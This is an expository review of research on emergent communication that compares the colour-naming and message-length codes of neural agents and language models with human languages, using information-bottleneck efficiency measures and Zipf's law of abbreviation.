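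The researchers varied the size of the vocabulary by adding random noise to the colour coordinates that the sender received. They compare this to the way a tree changes colour over time, which makes a very exact colour term of little use for referring to it. They used ten levels of noise, with variances from 1 to 512, and ran 25 experiments at each. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of about 23 units, nearly as large as the spread of the colour chips from light to dark. The agents used fewer words as the noise increased, and their final vocabularies ranged from 3 to 11 words across all runs. Adding noise to the messages also reduced the number of words.

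For each number of words, Kågebäck and colleagues calculated how uncertain an ideal listener remains about the chip after hearing the word. By this measure, the agents' systems, too, were about as informative as human languages of the same size, and both were much more informative than random partitions. But size here means the number of words, not I(X;M), so the result doesn't place the agents on the information bottleneck plot.

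Most of these agents exchanged continuous messages during training, but noise in the channel makes such messages put nearly all their weight on a single word. Training with discrete messages took longer and produced similar systems. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that the study also links simplicity to discreteness, because more noise makes a continuous channel more discrete. That may be true of noise in the messages, but noise in the colours reduced the vocabulary even though the noise in the messages stayed constant. In that experiment, agents used fewer words because they had less reliable information to convey.

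The trade-off agents make depends on the details of the simulation, although Chaabouni and colleagues call the 2020 study converging evidence that networks naturally optimize it whatever those details are. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, studied the game again using information bottleneck measures. They trained the agents with REINFORCE and varied the number of available words directly, from 3 to 10 and also 100. Communication alone produced systems with complexity well above the range of the surveyed languages, which they give as 0.84 to 2.65 bits.

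These agents used a fully discrete channel, so discreteness alone doesn't keep a code simple. The games' rewards probably explain much of the difference. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, a fine distinction rarely matters because the distractor is always some distance away. In the reconstruction game, each finer distinction brings the receiver's guess closer to the target and earns a higher reward. Noise limits how fine the distinctions become, and Kågebäck and colleagues write that it plays a role similar to the complexity penalty in the information bottleneck.

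Carlsson and colleagues found that complexity stayed within the human range, even with 100 words available, when they simulated many generations of agents that learned from earlier ones. Each new pair first learned from 300 colour-word pairs produced by its predecessors, and then played the game. When agents learned this way but didn't communicate, the systems tended to be too simple, and about 6 percent had a single word for all colours.

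Tucker and colleagues trained agents in another two-candidate color game. Agents trained only to succeed came close to the curve, with an average efficiency loss of 0.06 or 0.08 depending on the type of network. Adding rewards for informativeness and simplicity reduced the loss to 0.024. This supports the finding that success in such a game is enough for near-efficiency. However, complexity among the success-only agents varied only when the researchers changed the number of available symbols, so the results don't support the idea that the game also determines a human-like range of complexity. Tucker and colleagues criticize such studies, including Kågebäck's and Chaabouni's, for relying on outside factors such as noise or a fixed vocabulary size to explain why languages differ.

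### Does efficiency need human biology?

Chaabouni and colleagues infer that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on specifically human constraints and is "a general property of discrete communication systems." Their networks developed efficient codes even though they have no vocal tract, don't get tired and have no reason to avoid effort, so human laziness can't be necessary for efficiency.

The agents' results are compatible with people having simple vocabularies because extra words are tiring to learn or use, since two different processes can lead to the same region of the plot. Chaabouni and colleagues treat a common cause as a hypothesis.

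Human biology also plays a part in the experiment. The agents receive colors as coordinates in CIELAB, a model of human color perception, and the researchers used CIELAB distances to choose the distractors. The curve is based on meanings defined in the same space, with a width that Zaslavsky and colleagues chose to match a difference people can comfortably see. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a sender will tend to give neighboring colors the same word. This improves the accuracy score, which counts confusing neighbors as a small error. Kågebäck and colleagues' agents had the same advantage, since their reward was also based on CIELAB.

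A naming system can score well on this measure largely by grouping neighboring colors. Carlsson and colleagues generated artificial systems by choosing random points in CIELAB as category centers and making each category's word more likely for chips near its center. These systems tended to be more efficient than the surveyed languages, although they involved no learning or communication. But systems that divided the chart by hue alone were not especially efficient, and neither were Chaabouni and colleagues' agents trained at a temperature of 10, which had the same inputs as their other agents.

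One could test how much the agents' codes depend on human colour perception by giving the sender an arbitrary label for each chip, while still choosing distractors by CIELAB distance. The agents could then learn which colours are similar only from the game. Efficient codes would be evidence that communication can produce efficient categories without a human-like sense of colour. If the researchers also chose distractors without regard to CIELAB, there would be no reason to expect codes near the human curve.

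The other half of the inference, that efficiency is a property of communication, is also uncertain. Carlsson and colleagues' learning-only agents never communicated, but their naming systems were quite efficient for their complexity. Infants and some animals also seem to group colours into categories without having words for them, which suggests that part of the structure precedes communication.

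*Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression* (2025), a more recent study, also points towards learning. It tested large language models, which are not trained to name colours efficiently. In an English colour-naming task, the models' colour naming varied widely in complexity, and larger models trained to follow instructions were more efficient and closer to English speakers. Because such models learn from human text, they might only be repeating human habits, so the study also simulated the cultural evolution of artificial colour-naming systems. Its title attributes the outcome to a learning bias, but that bias could itself come from human language, even if the models don't copy particular colour words.

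## Does an efficient code have to resemble a human one?

Two naming systems can lie equally close to the information bottleneck curve and still divide the colors quite differently. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents developed codes about as efficient as human languages, but Carlsson and colleagues point out that the agents' categories did not always resemble human ones. If most efficient systems looked human, an efficient code would be good evidence that agents and people name colors for similar reasons. Carlsson and colleagues therefore checked how closely efficient systems resemble human ones when nobody has learned or used them.

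### Random systems that score well

To build the random systems mentioned earlier, they picked a few of the 330 color chips as the centers, or prototypes, of words. If d is the CIELAB distance between a chip and the prototype of word m, the probability of using that word for the chip is

q(m|chip) ∝ exp(−η d²).

The number η sets how sharp the boundaries between words are, and Carlsson and colleagues drew it at random between 0.001 and 0.005 for each system. In a system with two words, a chip that lies 20 units from one prototype and 40 from the other gets the nearer word 77 percent of the time at η = 0.001 and more than 99 percent of the time at η = 0.005. They made 100 systems for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words and kept only those whose complexity fell within the range of the surveyed languages.

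The random systems tended to be more efficient than the surveyed languages. Of the 800 random systems, 38 percent resembled none of those languages. These systems also tended to be more efficient than the languages, and they were slightly more efficient than the random systems that did resemble one (P = 0.019).

The 38 percent figure depends on a cutoff that involves some judgment. For each of three languages, the researchers found a random system that looked unlike the language, even though no other language was closer to that system. The smallest gNID in these pairs was 0.29, so they counted a system as unlike human languages if its gNID to the nearest one was at least 0.29. For comparison, Zaslavsky and colleagues found an average gNID of 0.18 between a language and its matching optimal system.

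Two color-naming systems can be equally efficient and very different. In a simplified case, equally frequent colors are spaced evenly around a circle, and three words each cover a third of it. Turning the boundaries by half a category changes neither the complexity nor the accuracy. But each old word now overlaps equally with two new ones, so knowing the old word provides only 0.58 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the new one, and the gNID is 0.63. Real color space is not symmetrical, which is why most languages score better than rotated versions of themselves, but the random systems show that it still allows many good solutions.

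The human languages' disadvantage may come partly from noisy data. Their naming probabilities come from small groups of speakers and include those speakers' mistakes, while the random systems follow an exact formula. But this noise can't explain why systems unlike human languages score as well as human-like ones.

Closeness to the curve is therefore weak evidence that two naming systems arose in the same way. This doesn't refute Zaslavsky and colleagues' theory, which also predicts that the systems exactly on the curve will resemble real languages, as most of them do. But inferring that agents' codes and human language share a cause requires evidence about their categories as well as their efficiency.

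### Generations that learn and then play

Carlsson and colleagues next looked for a process that would produce human-like systems without the bottleneck objective. They used neural iterated learning, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each generation has a new sender and a new receiver with random parameters, and goes through three phases.

In the learning phase, the sender learns to predict words from colors, using color-word pairs from the previous generation's sender. The first generation learns from random pairs. The receiver then learns by playing the reconstruction game from Kågebäck and colleagues' study while the sender stays fixed. In the interaction phase, the two play the same game, and both learn from the shared reward. In the transmission phase, the sender names 300 randomly drawn chips, and these pairs become the next generation's training data. The draws can repeat,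 so a new sender sees at most about 200 of the 330 chips on average and has to generalize to the rest. A run ends after 250 generations, or sooner if complexity and accuracy have changed by less than 0.1 bit over the last ten.

The researchers ran this 100 times for each of nine vocabulary sizes. The final systems had a median inefficiency of 0.07, against 0.09 for the random systems, and were more similar to their nearest human language. As a stricter test, they started the process from each of the 302 random systems that were unlike any human language. The average gNID to the nearest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while median inefficiency fell only from 0.09 to 0.07. The process moved already efficient systems towards human ones, and measuring efficiency alone would have shown little of this change.

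The three-word color systems in the surveyed languages differ from the one that is optimal under the bottleneck theory. Most of the three-word systems that evolved fell into a cluster resembling the human ones, and a smaller cluster resembled the theory's optimal system. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the human solution is nearly optimal and easier for cultural evolution to reach than the optimum. With four words, 93 percent of the systems belonged to clusters that closely matched both a human language and the optimal system. The other 7 percent had separate blue and green terms but no clear term for dark colors, a combination absent from the survey.

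Learning alone made the systems too simple and communication alone made them too complex, so the evidence that both are necessary concerns complexity. Carlsson and colleagues report no gNID for either variant, so it is unclear whether learning or communication does more to make the categories human-like. The agents also drew colors with frequencies that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from the surveyed languages, so the simulation included a little information about human naming from the start.

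Carlsson and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that convexity sets human categories apart by making them easy to learn. A category is convex if any color lying between its members also belongs to it. They measured this by drawing the smallest convex region around a category's chips and calculating what share of the chips inside it belonged to the category. Human systems, random systems and systems that divided the chart by hue alone were all highly convex. A sender that saw 300 examples generalized the two artificial kinds at least as well as the human kind. So neither convexity nor ease of learning in a single generation distinguishes human systems from these artificial ones.

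### Adding a penalty on complexity

Tucker and colleagues took a more direct route and put the trade-off into the agents' training objective. Their agents maximize

λ_U × success − λ_I × (average of D[x‖x̂ₘ]) − λ_C × I(X;M).

Success means choosing the target over one distractor. The second term rewards informativeness by penalizing the mismatch D from the bottleneck model, and the third term penalizes complexity.

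Success at a task and informativeness are different goals. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver keep a car straight. The best words for this task are "straight" and "veering". The most informative words about the steering angle would instead divide all the angles in half, even if both halves then include angles that keep the car straight.

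The sender turns a color into a point in a continuous space and sends the nearest learned point as its symbol, so some symbols are closer together than others. Ordinary agents use one-hot symbols, which are all equally far apart. The researchers trained the agents for 40 epochs, then raised the complexity penalty in small steps over another 50. As the penalty rose, the code became simpler and passed through the whole range of complexity in the survey. One of the simpler codes, with five symbols, resembled color naming in Ifugao, and a finer one resembled color naming in Chiquitano.

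The table compares these agents with others that trained only to succeed, and with ideal bottleneck systems. Lower numbers are better.

| Systems | gNID to human languages | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with all three terms | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| One-hot agents, success only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Agents with symbols in a continuous space, success only | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ideal bottleneck systems | 0.18 | 0 |

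The agents trained only to succeed were near the curve, but they resembled human languages much less than that might suggest. Most of the improvement appears to come from the added training terms rather than the continuous space. One-hot agents trained with the same terms did about as well as the best agents in the table.

The gNID score also depends on how many different systems a method produces, because Tucker and colleagues compare each human language with the nearest artificial system. Gradually raising the penalty yields a system at every level of complexity, so each language has a close counterpart. Training for success alone produced no such continuous range. Producing systems that resemble no language doesn't worsen the score. Carlsson and colleagues instead compare each artificial system with the nearest language, so their 0.25 is not comparable with the 0.151 here.

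The agents' small advantage over ideal bottleneck systems may partly reflect the small extra penalty on message entropy. Tucker and colleagues write that this penalty biased the agents towards more human-like naming at a given level of complexity, so the resemblance is less surprising.

Building the pressure into the objective shows that networks can move along the curve by small adjustments, so a vocabulary can become coarser or finer without passing through an inefficient stage. It also offers a simple account of why languages differ, which is that communities give different weights to complexity. But the experiment can't explain why a community would have one weight rather than another, or why agents or people economize at all, since the researchers built that pressure in. The agents' closeness to the curve is also partly expected, because their objective is close to the one that defines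 the curve, and the color frequencies and the noise in what the sender sees come from the same model.

During training, the algorithm measures informativeness by comparing the receiver's reconstruction with the sender's internal representation, but people have no direct access to each other's minds. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people could estimate informativeness.

Carlsson and colleagues argue that the explicit penalty may be unnecessary, because passing a language on to new learners already favors simplicity. This explanation is better in one respect, since every child learns from a limited sample. But their procedure also involves choices, such as using 300 examples, and they say they don't yet know which of its features matter.

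### Does learning make languages simple, and use make them accurate?

Carlsson and colleagues' results fit the idea that learning keeps vocabularies simple while communication keeps them informative. Other researchers have argued that learning can do both. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments with chains of people, in which each participant learns made-up words from examples the previous participant produced, without communicating with anyone.

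These chains are useful because they can reveal what learners prefer. Suppose every learner is Bayesian with the same prior p(L) over languages, and picks a language with probability p(L|d) after seeing data d. If one generation's languages are distributed according to the prior, their data have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d|L) p(L), and the next generation's languages have the distribution

Σ p(L|d) p(d) = p(L).

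Once a chain reaches the prior, it therefore stays there, and under fairly general conditions it approaches the prior from any starting point. People are not exactly Bayesian, but this result explains why researchers treat the end of a chain as evidence about learners' biases.

In 2013, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths started chains of learners from random color categories and found that over 13 generations the categories came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Carstensen and colleagues later reanalyzed these chains and reported that the categories had also become more informative. Carr and colleagues disputed that interpretation in 2020, arguing that learners favor only simplicity, and that simple categories often happen to be informative because they group similar things together.

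Carr and colleagues' experiment used four made-up words and 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, with eight values of each. Each participant learned the words for half of the circles and then named all 64. Of the 12 chains, eight ended with words that depended only on the angle, two with words that depended only on size, and two with no meaningful distinctions.

If people judged similarity by both features equally, the one-feature systems would be a poor choice for someone who wanted to be informative. With four square blocks, each covering four angles and four sizes, the average squared distance from a circle to the center of its category would be 2.5 steps. With four strips, each covering two angles and all eight sizes, it would be 5.5. Strips are easier to describe, though, because the rule uses only one feature. The chains therefore support Carr and colleagues'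 view.

In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed both sets of chains with the information bottleneck and reached a different conclusion. The chains moved towards the curve over generations, and most settled at an intermediate complexity. In each experiment, all but two of the final systems were more efficient than all 1,000 of their permuted versions. The researchers infer that people weigh simplicity against accuracy even when they don't communicate.

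The analysis of the circles depends on how people perceive similarity. Imel and colleagues gave angle a weight of 0.7 and size 0.3, because more chains came closest to the curve with this weighting than with any other. They note that a fixed weight can't create a trend over generations. But with these weights the square blocks are still tighter than the strips, with average squared distances of 1.25 and 1.75, and strips become tighter only when the weight on angle exceeds 0.8. The chains may therefore have become more efficient without finding the most informative way to use four words. The comparison with permuted versions shows that the final systems were orderly, but it doesn't show that learners were trying to be informative, since even random prototypes can yield efficient systems.

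Imel and colleagues acknowledge that their result could be an artifact of the experimental design. For example, participants in the color experiment may have seen equally many examples of every word, which would help keep rare words in use, whereas children hear some words less often than others.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest how a bias towards simplicity could act like a bias towards informativeness. They treat learning and communication as two compression problems. A learner compresses experience into categories, and a speaker compresses meanings into words. If learners generalize from one color to its neighbors the same way speakers extend a word's meaning, a match Gyevnar and colleagues call iconicity, the two problems have the same best solutions. Without iconicity, learners can miss efficient systems. For example, a learner who thinks of numbers as exact small sets may skip a word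 like "a few", which suits approximate quantities.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested the idea by simulating children who learn the color words of each surveyed language. Each simulated learner is a grid of 169 cells, and each cell stores a color and a word. Every new example changes the most similar cell and its neighbors, and the affected neighborhood shrinks as learning proceeds. The learners began with effectively one word for everything and stayed near the curve as their vocabularies grew. They were never more efficient than the language they were learning. If they had been, that might have indicated a separate preference for informativeness. The researchers conclude that for color, learning alone can account for how languages evolve.

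That conclusion seems too strong. The learners moved towards informative vocabularies because their examples came from already informative languages. They also learned inefficient artificial languages, though less easily in some cases. The study shows that learning can preserve efficiency and pass through efficient stages, but explaining how languages evolve also requires accounting for what happens when each generation learns from the imperfect output of the last. In Carlsson and colleagues' simulations, this made vocabularies too simple unless the agents also communicated.

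Evidence from grammar supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Fedzechkina and colleagues reported that learners of an artificial language used optional case markers more informatively than in the input they learned from. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, Smith and Culbertson failed to replicate this and suggested that learners had merely preferred longer forms for unusual events. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik caution that learning and use are not cleanly separate in real life, and expect that models including both will best explain language change.

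### Play can also pull names away from human ones

Communication can make a code more accurate without making it more like a human one. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained senders and receivers on English color names that people had used in a game with three colors. The agents then played such a game with each other, with the distractors visible to the sender. Playing raised their success rate from 87 to 94 percent, but average convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the human data, and the words drifted far from their English meanings. The sender and its only receiver had apparently formed private agreements, in which a word such as "green" could cover scattered patches of color.

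Zhang and colleagues expected such agreements to be harder to form with a variety of partners, so they let one sender play with up to 30 receivers in turn. Convexity rose to 0.31, close to the human value, but the words drifted even further from English. The categories therefore became more human-like in shape but less so in content. Showing the agents more examples of rare words during the first stage reduced the drift. The researchers consider 30 receivers with a moderate number of extra examples the best overall balance, although other settings came closer to human values on individual measures.

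In most of these games, one network always sends and the other always receives, whereas people do both. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents that took turns at both roles. The receiver also learned to imitate the sender's choice of symbol. After two million rounds of a game with three colors, the agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, and two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 93 percent of the time. About nine symbols made up 95 percent of their messages. Groups with fixed senders and receivers succeeded 97 percent of the time, but two senders chose the same symbol only 6 percent of the time. The receivers had learned to understand each sender's private code, and the group used about 30 symbols.

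Cultural transmission can reduce a vocabulary even without successive generations, because agents that learn from each other come to share one code. Newcomers also learned the more uniform codes in about half the time. Toquebiau and colleagues did not measure bottleneck efficiency or compare the codes with human color names, so a shared code might be one that no human community would use. The training objective also included imitation. Without it, two agents chose the same symbol 76 percent of the time and used about 20 symbols.

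### Passing color words between language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, repeated the human color chains with large language models as the learners. (The discussion of learning biases cites an earlier version of this study under another title.) The prompt showed a model some examples, each pairing a made-up word with three numbers that encoded a color, and asked it to choose a word for each of the 330 chips. The prompt labeled the numbers "features" and did not mention color. A sample of the model's answers became the examples for the next generation. The chains started from random systems with 2 to 14 words.

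All four models moved towards the bottleneck curve, typically within about four generations, and their systems became more like human languages. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the human range of complexity, while the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models ended up with simple systems. Gemini's final systems became clearly less efficient and less human-like when the researchers rotated them around the color wheel, but the results for the other models were less conclusive.

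These chains involved no communication, so they add to the evidence that learning can lead to efficient systems. They also suggest that how much learning simplifies a vocabulary depends on the learner. Imel and Zaslavsky think the weaker models may have struggled to generalize from many examples at once, since the 14-word condition required 84. A learner that can keep track of more examples loses fewer distinctions in each generation, so communication has less to restore. This may be one reason chains of people and of Gemini kept intermediate vocabularies while Carlsson and colleagues' small networks often lost too many words.

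The numbers in the prompt were not CIELAB coordinates, so they did not directly encode how similar colors look to people. But the models may have learned this from human text, which often describes colors with numbers. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini pairs of numbers for the size and angle of the circles, it struggled, possibly because it had not learned from text what such numbers look like.

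Given pictures of the circles instead of numbers, Gemini did develop orderly categories. In the chains that Imel and Zaslavsky show, these categories became more compact over the generations and depended on both size and angle. People who learned words for the same kind of circles never divided them that way.

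## Do agents use short messages for frequent meanings?

Message entropy depends on how often each message occurs, not on its length. Replacing every English word with its own thirty-letter string would change neither the entropy of the vocabulary nor its place on the information bottleneck plot. But length matters to people because they have to say and hear words, and human languages mostly give common meanings short words. Neural agents that can choose the length of their messages tend to make all of them long, and the most frequent ones longest.

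### The law of abbreviation

Zipf observed in 1935 that more frequent words tend to be shorter. *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* cites tests on 986 languages from 80 families, all of which showed a negative correlation between word frequency and length. Researchers have found the same pattern in some animal signals, including those of dolphins and macaques, but *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation* reports no such effect for human signs that depict what they stand for.

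Zipf explained the law by least effort, and information theory makes the argument precise. If meaning i has probability pᵢ and a word of length lᵢ, the average length of a word in use is

L = Σ pᵢ lᵢ.

Suppose that a frequent meaning i has a longer word than a rare meaning j. Swapping the two words shortens the average by

(pᵢ − pⱼ)(lᵢ − lⱼ),

which is positive. A vocabulary with the lowest possible average length can't contain any such pair, so it must obey the law. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2015), in *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation*, prove this for any cost of effort that rises with length.

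In the following example, four meanings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and both codes use the same four strings.

| Meaning | Probability | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 111 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 110 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0 |
| Average length | | 1.75 | 2.625 |

Code 1 has message lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3, and code 2 has message lengths of 3, 3, 2 and 1, so code 2's messages are 50 percent longer on average. Both codes give each meaning its own message, so both have a message entropy of 1.75 bits. That is also the minimum for the task if the receiver must identify the meaning and has no information of its own. A code can therefore have the lowest possible entropy and still use much longer messages than it needs to.

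The law isn't proof that anyone is saving effort, however. If a monkey hits typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, the "words" it types also obey the law, because a longer word requires it to miss the space bar more times. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues object that a monkey's words have no agreed meanings and that their statistics differ from those of real languages. In *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2020), they add that random typing is itself an optimal code, since it makes the shortest strings the most probable. But a code can be optimal whatever process produced it, so this leaves open whether effort shaped human words. A talk abstract, UC Irvine's *The Evolution of Linguistic Regularities and Exceptions* (2025), announces a simulation by Sóskuthy in which the law may emerge from simple communication with no explicit pressure for short forms. Experimenters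 can also test this by training neural agents without that pressure.

### Long messages for frequent inputs

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained agents on a reconstruction game with 1,000 inputs. The r-th most frequent input had a probability proportional to 1/r, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in natural language. The most frequent input came up 13 percent of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The inputs shared no features, so the sender had to invent a name for each.

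Both agents were recurrent networks (LSTMs), and the sender chose when to end each message. The researchers tried alphabets of 3, 5, 10, 40 and 1,000 symbols and maximum lengths of 2, 6, 11 and 30, counting the end marker. They kept runs in which the receiver identified more than 99 percent of inputs, about half of the runs in the settings they analyzed. Agents needed many more possible messages than inputs to reach that accuracy.

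The table shows average message length, weighted by the frequency of the inputs, when the maximum was 30.

| Alphabet size | Shortest possible code | Random typing | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

With 40 symbols, 1,561 different messages have at most three symbols, so no input needed a longer message. For comparison, the 1,000 most common English words average 3.68 letters when weighted by frequency.

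With 5, 10 or 40 symbols, the agents gave the longest messages to the most frequent inputs, and the average length was greater than if the same lengths had been assigned to inputs at random (p < 10⁻⁵). With 1,000 symbols, nearly every message reached the maximum length, and length no longer depended on frequency. Chaabouni and colleagues call the code "anti-efficient" and note that a large survey of human and animal communication found no significantly anti-efficient system.

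However, the tendency to give frequent inputs longer messages is small compared with the overall excess length. In a replication with 40 symbols, the average message length was 29.6 when every input counted equally and 29.91 when inputs were weighted by frequency. Frequent inputs could hardly have had much longer messages, since almost all messages were already near the length limit.

The entropy of these codes is still as low as the task allows. In a reconstruction game like this one, every successful code has about the same entropy as the inputs, here 7.5 bits, however long its messages are. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Kharitonov and colleagues' result.

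### Why the messages are long

Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the long messages to an imbalance between the agents. Longer messages are easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender is not penalized for sending them. The researchers tested this explanation by examining untrained agents.

Untrained senders chose every symbol, including the end marker, with equal probability, like the monkey at the typewriter. When the researchers rejected repeated messages, small alphabets produced codes that obeyed the law. But a sender choosing at random among 40 symbols rarely picks the end marker, so its messages already average about 21 symbols before training. Much of the length seen with large alphabets is therefore not a result of training. With 5 symbols, random messages average only 5, so training accounts for most of the increase.

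To test the effect on receivers, the researchers fed several codes to 50 untrained networks and measured how far apart the messages were in each network's internal representation. The trained agents' messages were the furthest apart, and human words were fairly close together, so a new receiver would find the agents' code easier to learn. But the agents' messages also repeat symbols far more than human words do, so this comparison can't show that length alone makes the difference.

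In the replication reported in *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020), accuracy stayed low until the average message was longer than 25 symbols, which fits the idea that long messages help agents learn. Once the agents had learned the game, Rita and colleagues replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the receiver's answer changed. On average, only 3.33 symbols per message, or 11 percent, affected the answer, and they were all near the end. With the other symbols removed, the messages obeyed the law of abbreviation and were close to the shortest possible length. The agents seem to have developed an efficient code but put many uninformative symbols in front of it.

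However, the test can't fully distinguish padding from backup symbols. If two symbols carry the same information, replacing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as useless.

Part of the length may also come from the training method. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, point out that once a sender has learned to end a message at a certain point, entropy regularization lowers the high probability of the end marker there, making the sender more likely to continue. When they reduced the regularization term's weight at later positions, messages became shorter, but frequent inputs still got longer messages than rare ones. Chaabouni and colleagues also saw their main results with other training methods, including Gumbel-Softmax, which normally doesn't use the term. So regularization is probably one cause of the long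 messages, but not the only one.

### A cost on length and an impatient receiver

If the problem is that long messages take the sender no effort, a penalty on length should help. Chaabouni and colleagues added the message length, multiplied by a constant α, to the loss. With 40 symbols and α = 0.5, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and the code followed Zipf's law of abbreviation. Message length increased as frequency fell among the 40 most frequent inputs, and was roughly equal for the rest. With 1,000 symbols and α = 1, the code was close to the shortest possible. However, the agents learned more slowly, and fewer runs succeeded as α rose. Training failed altogether when α was above 1.

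Rita and colleagues combined a length cost with a change to the receiver. An ordinary receiver answers once, after the end marker. Theirs makes a guess after every symbol, and its loss is the average over all the guesses, so the sender benefits from putting useful information first. They also made the length cost depend on how well the agents were doing:

cost per symbol = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10.

The penalty on message length has a weight of 0.1 at perfect accuracy but only about 0.01 at 95 percent, so the agents can explore long messages before they have to shorten them. The system is called LazImpa, for its "lazy" sender and "impatient" receiver. The experiments used 1,000 inputs, 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30, and all six runs succeeded.

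| Code | Average length, inputs counted equally | Average length, weighted by frequency | Share of symbols that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 11% |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 3.78 | 60% |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | not measured |
| Shortest possible code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 100% |

The lengths of LazImpa's messages are very close to those of words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. The remaining waste is mostly at the end of messages, because the receiver can usually identify the answer before reading the last symbols. People also often recognize a word before it ends. *Greater Early Disambiguating Information for Less-Probable Words* argues that this incremental processing has shaped human vocabularies, with less probable words carrying more identifying information early on.

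Rita and colleagues also tested each change alone. With only the impatient receiver, the code obeyed the law, but messages still had about 20 symbols. Averaging the loss over the receiver's guesses may explain this length, because padding the end of a message lowers the average. For example, if the first two guesses have losses of 4 bits and 2 bits and every later guess is perfect, the average is 2 bits for a three-symbol message and 0.3 bits for a 20-symbol one. Rare inputs are harder to guess at first, so they gain more from padding, which may be why they got the longer messages.

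With only the length cost, messages stayed near the maximum length. An ordinary receiver relies on the last symbols, so shortening a message lowered accuracy, which switched the cost off. Rita and colleagues conclude that efficiency requires constraints on both agents. That holds for their variable cost, but the constant cost of 0.5 had produced the law of abbreviation in the same game with an ordinary receiver. The impatient receiver makes messages shorter and training more reliable.

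Galke and Raviv cite this work as a case in which theoretically motivated biases resolved a mismatch between agents and people. The result supports Zipf's explanation, since the law appeared when the sender was penalized for long messages. But the researchers chose the size of the penalty and how it grew, so the close match with human word lengths is weaker evidence than the appearance of the law.

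### Noise

Ueda and Washio tested a less direct pressure toward short messages. People have limited memory for what they are about to say, so a long word might be harder to produce even without a penalty on length. To simulate this, the researchers added random noise to the sender's internal memory at each step of training. In separate experiments, they added noise to the receiver's memory or replaced some symbols with others during transmission. Their game had 256 inputs of unequal frequency and 40 symbols.

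The table gives the rank correlation between an input's frequency and the length of its message. A positive number means that more frequent inputs tend to have longer messages.

| Noise | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sender's memory | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.008 |
| In the receiver's memory | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.268 |
| In the channel | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.249 |

Without noise, the correlation was 0.327. Strong noise in the sender's memory removed it, so the agents stopped favoring long messages for frequent inputs, but they did not start favoring short ones. Ueda and Washio suggest that noise builds up as the sender writes, which makes long messages hard to produce consistently. Noise in the receiver's memory had little effect, perhaps because the receiver could forget the start of a message without losing anything it needed.

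Noise in the channel made the messages more redundant, as information theory predicts, since repetition protects a message against errors. A noisy channel is therefore a reason to use longer words. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) lists noise, along with least effort and impatience, among the constraints that agents may need to develop a code that obeys the law. The results support including noise only in part, and only when the noise is in the sender.

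The evidence is also limited. Only 6 of 32 runs succeeded with the strongest noise in the sender. In all the noise experiments, the researchers penalized messages of more than 30 symbols to make training work, and they acknowledge that this penalty resembles the artificial length cost they wanted to avoid.

### Models told to be brief

Large pretrained models already know a human language, so they can try to shorten it instead of inventing a code from nothing. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had such models play a referential game in which the sender and receiver both saw the same ten images. They gave the models instructions but did not train them for the game. In one condition, the sender described the target in ordinary language. In another, the researchers told it to invent and use a concise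 language for the images, and limited the length of its descriptions.

GPT-4o was right about pictures of flags 89 percent of the time with the invented language and 79 percent of the time with ordinary language when descriptions averaged ten characters. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, so the difference is about three times its standard error. The invented language also did better on everyday photographs at every length tested. When the receiver didn't know that the sender was using a special language, accuracy on flags fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, so much of the message was still readable as ordinary language or something near it.

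This shows that a model can pack more useful information into a few characters when asked. But it does little to explain the law of abbreviation, because the experiment told the models to be brief, which is a stronger pressure than any length penalty. It also didn't make some images more frequent than others, so there were no common meanings to shorten.

### When people shorten words

People, too, use long names when short ones save them nothing. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, taught 124 people names for two alien objects, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. Each object had its own seven-letter name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". Participants then had to choose names in one of four conditions:

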